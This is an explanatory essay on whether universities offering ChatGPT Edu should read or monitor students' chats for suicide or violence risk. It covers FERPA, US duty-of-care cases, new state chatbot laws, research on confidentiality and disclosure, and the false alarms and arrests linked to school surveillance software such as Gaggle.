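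The university should also be careful about where it files the messages. A report that campus police write for law enforcement is not an education record, so FERPA doesn't limit who may see it. Education records that the police receive from another office keep their protection, but officers may struggle to separate the two. Leaving the messages with the counselling service or the dean would be safer.

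### A contact chosen in advance

OpenAI's Trusted Contact doesn't work on campus accounts, but a university could itself ask students to name a contact. FERPA allows students to consent to disclosure in advance, and in 2007 the Department of Education published model forms that universities could give students at orientation. On the forms, students stated whether they were tax dependents and, if not, whether the university could share information with their parents.

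A university could ask a similar question when a student first signs in to ChatGPT Edu: "If we believe your life is in danger, whom may we call?" The consent would have to specify which records the university could share, why, and with whom. The student could also name someone she did not want the university to call, such as a violent father. Her objection wouldn't legally prevent the university from calling him in an emergency, but staff would know about the danger.

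Most universities already hold emergency contacts, usually for accidents, but a student may not want the same person to hear that she is suicidal. A separate question about whom to contact in that case would take a minute to answer. The main weakness is that a contact can help only after someone has noticed the danger. OpenAI's feature uses software and reviewers to detect it on personal accounts, whereas the university would depend on a roommate, a lecturer or the student herself.

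### From a roommate's report to a phone call

Suppose a university has adopted all of this. At 11 p.m., a student tells a residence adviser that she saw her roommate, Lena, tell ChatGPT that she wanted to die. Lena went out an hour ago and isn't answering her phone.

The adviser calls the dean and the counsellor on call. FERPA doesn't restrict any of this, because the information comes from what the roommate saw, not from a university record. Campus police check the library and the car park while the counsellor tries Lena's phone.

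At ten past eleven, the dean calls Lena's sister, whom Lena named as her contact. He says the university is worried about Lena's safety and asks if she knows where Lena is. She doesn't, but she says Lena has sounded hopeless for weeks.

The dean and the counsellor now consider opening the chat, because the threat is serious and urgent and Lena is not in any of the places they know to look. Her messages might show where she has gone, and her sister or the police could act on that. The dean and the counsellor agree to open the last two days of messages, which the IT employee on call sends to the counsellor.

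By half past eleven, the counsellor has found a draft of a goodbye in the conversation and a question about the last bus to Lena's home town, where her sister lives. The bus arrives at ten past twelve. The dean calls the sister again and tells her that Lena is probably on it and may be suicidal. He leaves out the rest of the conversation, including a failed exam and a complaint about the sister. The sister can reach the station in ten minutes, so they agree that he will call the local police only if Lena isn't on the bus.

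The next day, the dean records the threat, notes that he told the sister, and completes the log. The counsellor meets Lena and tells her who opened her messages, what they read and why.

If Lena had answered her phone at five past eleven, nobody would have needed to open any conversation. San Diego State staff could have done everything up to the first call to the sister without breaking the university's published promise. After that, they would have had to break it to find out about the bus.

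## When there is a legal duty to look or to act

FERPA allowed the dean to call Lena's sister but did not require it. Other laws can require an institution to act, and an institution that doesn't may have to pay damages. A *duty to monitor* requires an institution to look for danger it doesn't yet know about. A *duty to act* requires it to respond to danger it has learned of. A *duty to have a protocol* requires it to decide in advance what will happen when somebody appears to be in danger.

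American law seldom imposes a duty to monitor. One exception is the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, which applies to schools that take certain federal discounts on internet access. Their safety policies must include monitoring what minors do online. Congress was mainly worried about obscene images, and the act doesn't require schools to track identifiable users. It doesn't apply to universities.

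Duties to act are more common than duties to look. In California, teachers and many others who work with children must tell the authorities when they reasonably suspect abuse. A teacher who reads a 15-year-old's message about being beaten at home has to report it. If nobody at the school reads the message, the staff have no duty to act on it.

### Abuse images: a duty to report but not to search

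The federal law on child sexual abuse material explicitly makes the same distinction between reporting and searching. An online service that gains actual knowledge of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. A large service that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. The law does not require any service to monitor its users or search their content. OpenAI chooses to scan uploaded images, but it must report any apparent abuse material it finds.

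Congress had a constitutional reason to leave the search voluntary. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government and by anyone acting as its agent. If a law required companies to search, defendants could argue that the government had searched their files without a warrant, and ask a judge to exclude the evidence. In 2016 a federal appeals court treated even the national center, which had opened an email flagged by AOL's software, as an arm of the government. A law that required OpenAI to scan chats for planned crimes would face the same objection.

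### Therapists and threats

The best-known duty to act comes from a case at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student there, told a psychologist at the campus hospital that he intended to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

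In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court made an exception to the usual rule that nobody has to control another person's behaviour. The exception covers therapists because of their "special relationship" with their patients. A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect the likely victim. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so the court found that they owed her no duty.

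Under the words "should have," a therapist who overlooks plain signs can be liable even without actual knowledge. California later narrowed the rule by statute. A therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and the therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn the victim and the police.

*Tarasoff* would apply to a campus counsellor whose patient showed her a threatening chat. It doesn't directly apply to OpenAI, because it is not a therapist. The Tumbler Ridge families would need to persuade a court that a company can owe a similar duty once its employees have read a user's conversations and seen the danger.

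### Violence in the classroom

In 2009, Damon Thompson, a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, stabbed his classmate Katherine Rosen in a chemistry laboratory. She survived. Thompson had complained to staff for months that other students were insulting him, and campus clinicians had treated him after he reported hearing voices.

Rosen sued, and in *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018) the state's Supreme Court ruled that universities have a special relationship with their enrolled students. Universities must therefore use reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class and in other activities closely tied to the curriculum. The court did not extend this duty to students' social lives, and it accepted that a university can't prevent every attack.

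The ruling binds California State University (CSU). "Foreseeable" is a looser test than "known", so a jury can ask what a university should have realised from the information it had. The court did not tell universities to search private messages for more information. But if CSU had downloaded a student's chats without reading them, a victim's lawyer could argue that the university already had the warning.

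It is uncertain how far a California university's duty would extend to a student who is a danger only to herself. *Regents* was not about suicide, and in 1988 the same court refused to hold church counsellors liable for failing to prevent one.

### Nguyen and actual knowledge

Massachusetts has a clearer rule on suicide. Han Duy Nguyen, a 25-year-old graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), died by suicide in 2009, and his father sued the university. The state's Supreme Judicial Court ruled unanimously for MIT in May 2018, according to Goodwin (2018), the law firm that represented MIT.

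The court started from the rule that people generally have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide. But it reasoned that universities "are clearly not bystanders or strangers" to their students, as quoted in Troutman Pepper's *Dissecting the Massachusetts Ruling Recognizing a Duty for Higher Education Institutions*. It therefore recognised a limited duty for a university to take reasonable measures if it has actual knowledge that a student attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before enrolling, or has stated plans or intentions to do so.

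Nguyen's case met neither condition. According to Courthouse News, he had never told any MIT employee of such a plan, and his earlier attempts came well over a year before he enrolled. *Negligence on the Part of a University or College*, a summary in a psychiatry and law journal, explains that staff who aren't clinicians also don't have to infer suicidal intent that a student hasn't expressed. If a lecturer at a Massachusetts university saw the Chico State student's message, "I don't think I can keep doing this," the message alone would probably not create a duty, though most people would hope the lecturer asked what she meant.

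Once the duty exists, it is fairly easy to meet. According to George Mason University's summary of the case, the university should start its suicide prevention protocol if it has one. Otherwise, staff should contact the officials who can help the student get clinical care. If the student refuses care, the university should notify her emergency contact.

The ruling applies only in Massachusetts, and some lawyers think it goes too far. *Is There a Duty?*, a Michigan Law Review article that criticises earlier rulings of this kind, argues that administrators who aren't clinicians should have no duty to prevent suicide. It objects that courts have considered only whether the harm was foreseeable, and not the burden on colleges, their ability to prevent suicide, or the relationship they should have with their students. The Massachusetts court took some of this into account by tying the duty to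 actual knowledge. It described the modern university's relationship with students as "respectful of student autonomy and privacy", a passage quoted in Bowditch's *Mental Health and Campus Safety* (2018).

### Can a university protect itself by not knowing?

If a duty depends on knowledge, a university might seem safer knowing less. Its lawyer could argue for a confidentiality pledge like this:

1. A university has to act on a suicide risk only if it actually knows of an attempt or a stated plan.
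2. Staff who read students' chats would learn of such plans.
3. Staff who don't read the chats won't learn of them.
4. What the vendor's software detects does not count as the university's knowledge.
5. The university has no duty to look.

A university would then lower its liability by promising not to read chatbot conversations, and that incentive exists whatever its motives are. CSU's chief information officer gave privacy as the reason for its policy, and there is no need to doubt him.

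In Massachusetts, a university's duty to prevent suicide depends on actual knowledge of the risk. In California, foreseeability is enough to create a duty to protect against classroom violence. In a state whose courts impose no duty to prevent suicide, a pledge not to read chatbot conversations would give the university no legal advantage in suicide cases.

In the earlier campus example, staff who checked every flag would learn each week of 54 students who had written about planning or intending suicide. Under the Massachusetts rule, the university would then have to respond to all 54, which could overwhelm a small counselling centre. But the required response is modest, and a university that reliably starts its protocol faces little legal risk, because the risk comes mostly from knowing and doing nothing. A pledge not to read conversations therefore gives more legal protection to universities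 that are badly prepared to respond.

A promise not to read chats also blocks only one source of knowledge. When Lena's roommate told the residence adviser what she had seen, the university learned of a stated plan without reading any chats. It could not have defended inaction by citing the promise.

The claim that a university has no duty to look is generally sound, although it might not hold for information the university has already collected. The claim about the vendor's software is harder to judge.

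### When a flag becomes knowledge

If OpenAI's classifier labels a student's conversation "possible suicide risk" and nobody at the university hears about it, the law probably wouldn't treat the university as knowing about the label. An organisation is normally treated as knowing what its agents know if the information is material to the job they do for it. But OpenAI's job is to supply a chatbot, and its Edu terms don't commit it to looking for students in danger or sending universities the labels. It's also doubtful that a label no person has seen counts as anyone's knowledge.

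A court could more easily attribute a reviewer's knowledge to the university if the contract required OpenAI to look for students in danger and call the duty officer, because detection would then be part of OpenAI's job. A student's lawyer might also use FERPA to argue for attribution. A university that treats OpenAI as a "school official" when sharing records with it would have to explain why OpenAI is an outsider when it detects a suicide risk. That explanation would be awkward, but it might well succeed because the two areas of law use different tests.

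The law is less clear when an alert reaches the university but nobody reads it. In *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that an employee did not have "actual knowledge" of information in documents he had received but had not read. If a Massachusetts court reasoned the same way, an alert would not create a duty until somebody opened it. The Supreme Court was interpreting a federal pension statute, however, and it noted that electronic records could help prove that someone had looked. A university that set up an alert inbox but assigned nobody to check it could also face a separate claim that it had run the service carelessly. In California, an unread alert about an attack planned for a chemistry class would be strong evidence that the violence was foreseeable.

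The content of the alert matters too. A message that quotes the student's plan would give whoever read it actual knowledge of that plan, while a bare label such as "self-harm, high" would show only that software had flagged something. Most such labels could be wrong.

Under the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if the person believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The US Supreme Court set out this test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. It is uncertain whether a state court would apply it to a university's duty to prevent suicide.

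An ordinary confidentiality pledge would probably pass the test. A university with 40,000 users can be almost certain that some of them are writing about suicide this week, but the Massachusetts duty concerns a particular student's plans, and the university has no reason to suspect any particular student. It also has an honest reason not to look. A university would be in a much weaker position if it received alerts for a month, found that many were right, and switched them off to avoid having to respond.

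### Advertising the assistant for well-being

A university can also take on a duty voluntarily. Under a general rule of negligence law, someone who undertakes to protect another person must use reasonable care if carelessness would increase the danger, or if that person relied on the help.

Luke Tang attempted suicide in April 2015, during his first year at Harvard. Harvard required him to sign a "care contract" to stay enrolled, and he died by suicide that September. His family argued that Harvard had taken on a duty of care through the contract and its mental health services, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Tang Family Appeals Dismissal*.

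A trial judge disagreed in December 2022. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2023), he held that Harvard and two deans had met their duty by following emergency protocols and arranging clinical care, and that the care contract did not commit them to continuing care. The family appealed. A jury later cleared the one remaining defendant, an employee of Harvard's counselling service (Amponsah, *Jury Finds CAMHS Employee Melanie Northrop Not Negligent in 2015 Student Suicide*).

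A poster suggesting that stressed students "talk to ChatGPT" is unlikely to create a continuing duty if a contract with a student known to be at risk did not. A claim that the assistant "watches for signs of crisis" would be riskier for the university, because a worried friend might rely on it and not call anyone. Cal Poly warns that ChatGPT cannot contact emergency services, which makes such reliance less reasonable. Telling students plainly that nobody monitors their chats for emergencies has the same legal benefit.

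### What the chatbot laws require

States began requiring protocols for chatbots in late 2025. No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

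The first California law, SB 243, applies to the "operator" of a "companion chatbot". The operator must keep a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish its details. Under the protocol, the operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. A user injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The text is in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

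From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports cannot include personal information, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from them. The law doesn't require separate figures for each campus, so CSU may not learn how many referrals its students received.

New York's law is more explicit about detection. New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025) requires a provider of an "AI companion" to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. This comes close to a duty to monitor, but a program can do the monitoring, and the provider doesn't have to tell anyone but the user.

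On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which adds rules for users under 18. Successive summaries published by CalMatters (2026) show that earlier versions of the bill included a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. Legislators dropped that duty and kept a list of specific ones.

They also weakened the rule on alerting parents. As of June, the bill would have required a notice to a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). In the final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the rule applies only once the operator has concluded that the danger of a child's suicide or self-harm is "credible and imminent". The operator must then either notify a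 linked parent, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It can therefore comply without telling any relative at that point. The law requires operators to act on what they have determined, much as the Massachusetts court required of universities.

| | SB 243 (California) | New York's law | Adam's Law (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
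| In force | Since January 2026 | Since November 2025 | From January 2027, with most duties from July 2027 |
| Response to suicidal messages | Refer the user to a crisis service | Make reasonable efforts to detect them, and refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the child to a crisis service; if the threat is credible and imminent, also notify a linked parent or offer a direct line to help |
| Applies to a general assistant on campus? | Probably | Probably not | Mostly where users are under 18 |
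| Is the university an operator? | Possibly, especially a private one | Only if the assistant counts as an AI companion | Not if it offers the assistant exclusively for educational settings |
| Is the vendor an operator? | Probably | Only if the assistant counts as an AI companion | Probably |

If a CSU student writes about suicide to a chatbot, SB 243 may entitle her to a hotline number, but none of these laws requires anyone to alert her university, a counsellor, a friend or the police.

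### Whether a campus assistant counts

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT can do this, whatever a university bought it for. The Assembly committee's analysis names ChatGPT and Gemini as general-purpose models that can be companion chatbots. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, also expect the definition, which both California laws share, to include some general-purpose chatbots. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) predicts continuing uncertainty about such products.

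A university might try to claim SB 243's exemption for a bot "used only for" purposes such as productivity, internal research or technical assistance. The word "only" makes that difficult, because students write to ChatGPT about breakups as well as statistics, and San Diego State invites them to move their personal chats into the campus workspace. An employer whose assistant only answers questions about company documents would have a better case.

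New York defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes. A campus study assistant probably falls outside the law. This test fits the danger less well than California's, because the vendor's marketing makes little difference to a student in despair.

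Colorado passed a chatbot law in 2026 that requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong. A workspace open only to a university's members may not count as publicly available.

### Who the operator is

SB 243 defines an operator as any person who gives users in California access to a companion chatbot platform. OpenAI is one, and a university that buys accounts and hands them out might be too. Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that it could create legal risks for companies that deploy chatbots as well as those that build them. CSU, unlike a private university, could reply that California courts have often read "person" in a statute to exclude public bodies.

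The definition of an operator in Adam's Law excludes a college or university that offers a chatbot "exclusively for use in educational settings" and an employer that offers one exclusively to its personnel for workplace use. But these exclusions apply only to the new chapter on children's safety and don't amend SB 243's definition of an operator, so a private university could fall outside Adam's Law and still have to maintain a crisis protocol under SB 243.

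The phrase "exclusively for use in educational settings" is also unclear. A student who writes about her loneliness from bed at midnight is arguably not in an educational setting, even in a residence hall. San José State University's recent graduates, who can keep their accounts for a year, have an even weaker connection to one. High schools get no exclusion, although nearly all their pupils are under 18.

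The exclusion protects the university but doesn't mention its vendor, so if a 17-year-old first-year student uses ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI may have to follow the children's rules while her university does not. This division is sensible for anything that depends on the model, since CSU can't rewrite ChatGPT's replies. It makes less sense for decisions the university controls, such as whether to encourage students to bring in personal conversations. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, so OpenAI would have good reason to find out which campus users are minors.

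### The fight over exemptions

Companies and child-safety groups have both objected to these laws, often for opposite reasons. The technology industry group TechNet opposed SB 243 for fear it would stifle innovation, while Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California opposed its "industry-friendly exemptions", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter companion bill, AB 1064, which Common Sense Media had sponsored. AB 1064 would have kept minors away from chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence.

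Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI to propose a ballot measure on chatbots and children. The two halted it after other child-safety and civil society groups argued that the legislature should handle the issue, according to the Assembly committee. Adam's Law builds on the framework in that measure. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators removed burdens it considered excessive, and TechNet complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243. Other groups wanted a tougher bill.

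The argument has continued in other states. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, that technology companies were trying to shape the rules to exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general-purpose assistants would matter most to universities, because the rules would then not apply to ChatGPT Edu, Gemini or Copilot.

Some exemptions seem reasonable. A bot that only gives parcel delivery times doesn't need an externally audited suicide protocol. But an exemption based on a product's label or its buyer's intentions leaves people unprotected when they use the product differently. SB 243's exemption for certain video game characters is better designed, because it applies only if the character cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or other topics unrelated to the game. A similar test would deny an exemption to a university assistant that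 can discuss anything, which is probably the right result.

### Privacy objections

A crisis referral intrudes little on users' privacy if the program that writes the reply also detects the danger and keeps no record of it. Stronger duties require more data. Under Adam's Law, operators must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections designed for children. When a phone or computer can't supply a user's age, operators will have to determine it another way. According to Eichen and Leong, the state's proposed rules allow facial analysis and government identification but reject a user's own statement of her age. An adult student could therefore have to show identification to a company because some of its other users are minors.

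Liability can have a similar effect without any explicit duty to monitor. A company that might have to pay for every suicide it failed to prevent has a reason to scan more conversations, keep them longer and send more of them to human reviewers. Privacy advocates disagree about whether this is worth it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) supports New Jersey's A5607, which would make chatbot companies liable, because it believes they won't voluntarily put safety before profit. EPIC's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* quotes an article from the website Reclaim the Net that questions how much privacy people would lose under the same bill.

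Adam's Law will also require operators to keep some conversations longer. If an operator has notified a parent because of an imminent threat, it must preserve for at least three years the conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm. The same applies if it knows from the conversations that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, and it must then notify a parent where practicable, if it hasn't already. These records could help a family find out what happened, as the Raines wanted to. But a California university that tells its 17-year-old students that OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days will need to explain that, from July 2027, OpenAI may have to keep the conversations they most want to erase.

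## Whether monitoring helps, and whether it silences people

Opponents of monitoring often argue that people say less when they think someone is watching, so monitoring finds less. A 17-year-old in California, for example, might never start her most private conversations with a chatbot if she knew the company might have to keep them for years.

*Trust* here means people's willingness to disclose something sensitive and their willingness to keep using a service, both of which researchers can measure. A student who has lost only the first might use ChatGPT for statistics every day but never mention that she is thinking about suicide, and the university's usage figures would not show the loss.

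The argument that monitoring does net harm by silencing people depends on three claims. The first is that people know or suspect that someone might read their words. The second is that they hold back because of it. The third is that the harm from their silence outweighs the benefit of finding the people who still speak.

### What a promise of confidentiality changes

The best experiment on withholding information comes from medicine. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues played a recording of a doctor's appointment to 562 pupils at three suburban California high schools. They randomly assigned each pupil to a version in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or did not mention it. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire about what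 they would tell this doctor and whether they would go back.

When the doctor did not mention confidentiality, 39% were willing to talk about sex, drugs or their mental health. When the doctor promised confidentiality, either complete or with exceptions, 46.5% were. The promises had a larger effect on willingness to return, which rose from 53% to 67%. It was 72% when the doctor promised complete confidentiality and 62% when the doctor explained the exceptions. An institution that says it will act when a life is in danger may therefore lose some trust, but not all of it.

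These were ordinary pupils imagining an appointment, so the trial can't show what a suicidal teenager would do in a real one. In an earlier survey of 1,295 high school students, *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a quarter said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out, and 68% had concerns about the privacy of a school health centre.

Whether monitoring finds less depends on how much it reduces disclosure. Suppose 60 students a week on the earlier campus of 40,000 users would write about planning suicide if they trusted the university's promise. If disclosure fell in the same proportion as in the trial, about 50 would still write. A classifier that caught 90% of them would find 45, while a university that doesn't look would find none through the chats.

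The claim is wrong if taken literally, because monitoring nearly always finds more people than not monitoring. But about ten students would say nothing, and they would miss whatever the assistant might have told them, such as the number of a crisis line. Monitoring helps overall only if the response to the other 45 does enough good to outweigh both what those ten lose and the harm to students the classifier flags by mistake.

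The real drop could also be much larger, because Ford and colleagues compared a promise with no promise. They did not test a notice that a dean might receive alerts. If nine in ten students stopped writing about suicide, the classifier would find about five people, and 54 would have lost a place to talk. The claim is also more plausible as a comparison between two kinds of monitoring, since a system that calls the police might well find fewer students than one that tells a counsellor.

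### Homicide after duty-to-warn laws

Research on therapy offers some evidence that silencing people can lead to deaths. After the *Tarasoff* ruling, many American states required therapists to warn the likely victim when a patient made a serious threat, while others only allowed it. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards used these differences to estimate that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%.

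He explained the method in an earlier version, a chapter of his dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011). His model gives each state its own baseline and each year its own national effect, then estimates how far a state's homicide rate departs from both once the state has a law. Edwards used data from 1981 to 2003 and adjusted for unemployment, police spending, the spread of crack cocaine and other factors. Laws that merely permitted a warning had no clear effect.

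Some of his checks are reassuring. The laws did not consistently predict car theft, larceny or robbery, so his result probably doesn't just reflect a general rise in crime. When he left out killings by strangers, the estimated effect grew by about seven percentage points. That fits his theory, because a therapist can only warn someone the patient has made identifiable.

Edwards suggests that patients stopped talking about violent thoughts, or that therapists avoided risky patients, but he did not test which happened. Surveys he cites found that 25% of therapists in the 1970s, and 60% in 1993, thought patients had become more reluctant to talk. He acknowledges that therapists who dislike the law have a reason to exaggerate. If patients went quiet, chatbot users might too, but if therapists turned patients away, the result is weak evidence about software that accepts anyone with an account.

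There are good reasons to doubt the 5% figure. Edwards cites an estimate that people recently in contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share were similar, killings by such people would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. Edwards points out that the share would be larger if it also counted people whom the laws had driven away from treatment, but the implied effect would still be very large.

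Edwards's estimate also changed. A January 2010 draft put the rise at about 9%, according to *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010), a blog post that cited the draft as proof that warnings were malpractice. Economists often revise their estimates, but a drop of nearly half suggests that the result depends a good deal on how the model is built. Edwards also classified the laws himself, and counted four states as mandatory because their courts had indicated that they would impose a duty. Economists have since learned that his statistical method can mislead when states adopt a law in different years and its effect changes over time.

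A companion study, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013), found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with these laws but no effect among adults. Edwards used teenagers to test how the laws affected patients directly. But adults see therapists too, so it isn't obvious why a loss of trust would harm only the young. Together, the two studies make it plausible that mandatory warnings can backfire, but their results are too uncertain to predict how many chatbot users would stop confiding.

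### From doctors to software

People may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a doctor. According to research reviewed in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), people disclose more when they feel anonymous and when replies don't seem judgemental. Many users may also not think about who else could read their messages.

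Hadi Nezhad and colleagues watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks that involved personal details, such as writing emails and summarising documents. In the first of two sessions, the students concentrated on the work and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, whenever they tried to send something like a name or an address, a panel appeared with options to remove or disguise it. The students then became more aware of privacy and protected more of the information.

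The study was very small, and every student saw the panel in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change. The researchers also supplied the personal details, and removing a stranger's phone number is very different from deciding whether to admit to despair. Still, the result suggests that people hold back when they are reminded of the risk, not merely because the risk exists.

That creates an awkward incentive to scan chats quietly, because a university that did so might lose fewer disclosures than one that put a clear notice above the text box. But students would find out about the scanning once a dean visited one of them unexpectedly and she told her friends why.

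There is less evidence on continued use. Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo (2024), in *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI*, interviewed 13 chatbot users about privacy and cite a study of a chatbot called Emma, in which people with privacy concerns intended to use it less and did use it less often. Neither Gumusel and colleagues nor Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested whether people would accept alerts to a counsellor, friend or relative. There doesn't seem to be a published survey of university students on this question, although a university could run one in a week.

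The medical findings apply best to people who already worry about who is watching. They are a weaker guide to the consequences, because a student who distrusts her campus account can open a personal ChatGPT account within minutes, whereas a patient who distrusts her doctor may have nobody else to ask. The student might even be safer on a personal account, where OpenAI allows human review and offers Trusted Contact. Monitoring a campus assistant could therefore move students' conversations out of the university's view without stopping them.

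### Schools that scan everything

Many American middle and high schools, rather than promising confidentiality, buy software that searches pupils' emails, documents and web activity for signs of danger and sends alerts naming the pupil. According to RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024), administrators have turned to these tools because they lack the money and staff to deal with the youth suicide crisis. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity* reports that nearly 90% of teachers in one survey said their school had used technology to track pupils' activity in 2021–22, though that figure covers watching screens in class as well as looking for danger.

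For *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) searched procurement records and a directory of educational products, found 14 companies that sell this kind of monitoring, and then analysed their websites.

| What the companies' websites described | Companies, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring around the clock, including outside school | 12 |
| Monitoring of emails, documents or other communications | 12 |
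| Automated flags that use AI | 10 |
| A human review team | 6 |
| Crisis response by the company's own staff | 2 |

The companies that offer a crisis response may contact the police at their own discretion. Fewer than half described human review, so at many schools the first person to judge a flag is probably a staff member. But this information comes from the companies' own descriptions in early 2024 rather than from tests of the software. One company had almost no information on its site and declined to provide more.

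Parents, teachers and administrators mostly support monitoring to detect a risk of harm, while pupils' views are mixed, according to earlier research that O'Daffer and colleagues cite. That difference is unsurprising, since the software reads the pupils' messages.

The companies have had trouble with false alarms from the start. GoGuardian began by blocking pornography. After a pupil at a school testing its software died by suicide, an administrator asked whether better monitoring could have prevented the death, according to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018). GoGuardian built a system to look for signs of self-harm, but its keyword matching produced thousands of irrelevant alerts. The company then added AI, which it said was more accurate.

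### False alarms in Lawrence, Kansas

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, is unusually well documented because journalists and pupils have fought for its records. The district used Gaggle, a company that searches school accounts with AI. Gaggle sent it more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation (Lurye, 2025). More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

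Officials still thought over 400 alerts were worth attention. One in three is better than the one in eight from the earlier campus example, but the two figures measure different things. Gaggle also looks for nudity and other material, and an alert can be a real issue for a school even when nobody is in danger.

Gaggle also improved on the district's old keyword filter. The Lawrence Journal-World reported in December 2023 that the old filter had produced 546,572 detections since Gaggle's launch, and that most were false because the filter could not account for context. Gaggle still flagged pupils who described their struggles in college essays. One graduate told Lurye that it flagged her for editing a friend's essay that contained the words "mental health".

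Staff called pupils from a photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had wrongly flagged their pictures as containing nudity. Gaggle had already deleted the pictures from their accounts, so the pupils had to use their own backups to show that the alarm was false. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce such errors.

In August 2025, nine current and former pupils sued the district, alleging that the searches violated their rights to privacy and a free press. Student journalists objected that a source may not talk to a reporter whose notes the school can search. Administrators had agreed to exempt them from the monitoring, but the pupils allege that the district never kept this promise (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

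During the lawsuit the district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing the change. The new monitoring covers self-harm, violent or threatening content, and inappropriate images, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*. Student journalists who asked for the records waited months. A federal judge found that the district had not acted in good faith and ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal fees. A jury is due to hear the main case in January 2027.

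Lawrence is a good example of how an institution can lose trust by hiding changes and, if the pupils are right, breaking a promise. But nobody has measured whether its pupils now write less about suicide or abuse.

### What happens after an alert

The same kind of false alarm can lead to a friendly conversation in one school and an arrest in another. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about a tenth of the district's pupils. One girl was flagged for a short story with mildly violent imagery, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. She had to see the principal and thought it "a bit much", though she was glad the school took safety seriously. A counsellor in the district said alerts let her meet pupils she might not otherwise have known.

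A 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, chatting with friends on her school account, made a racist joke about killing people. Gaggle flagged it, and the police arrested her that morning. They strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight, according to her mother. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological assessment. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment".

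His objection is partly fair, since the software did not arrest anyone and a new Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. But a company that sells alerts to schools in a state with such a law can expect some jokes to lead to arrests.

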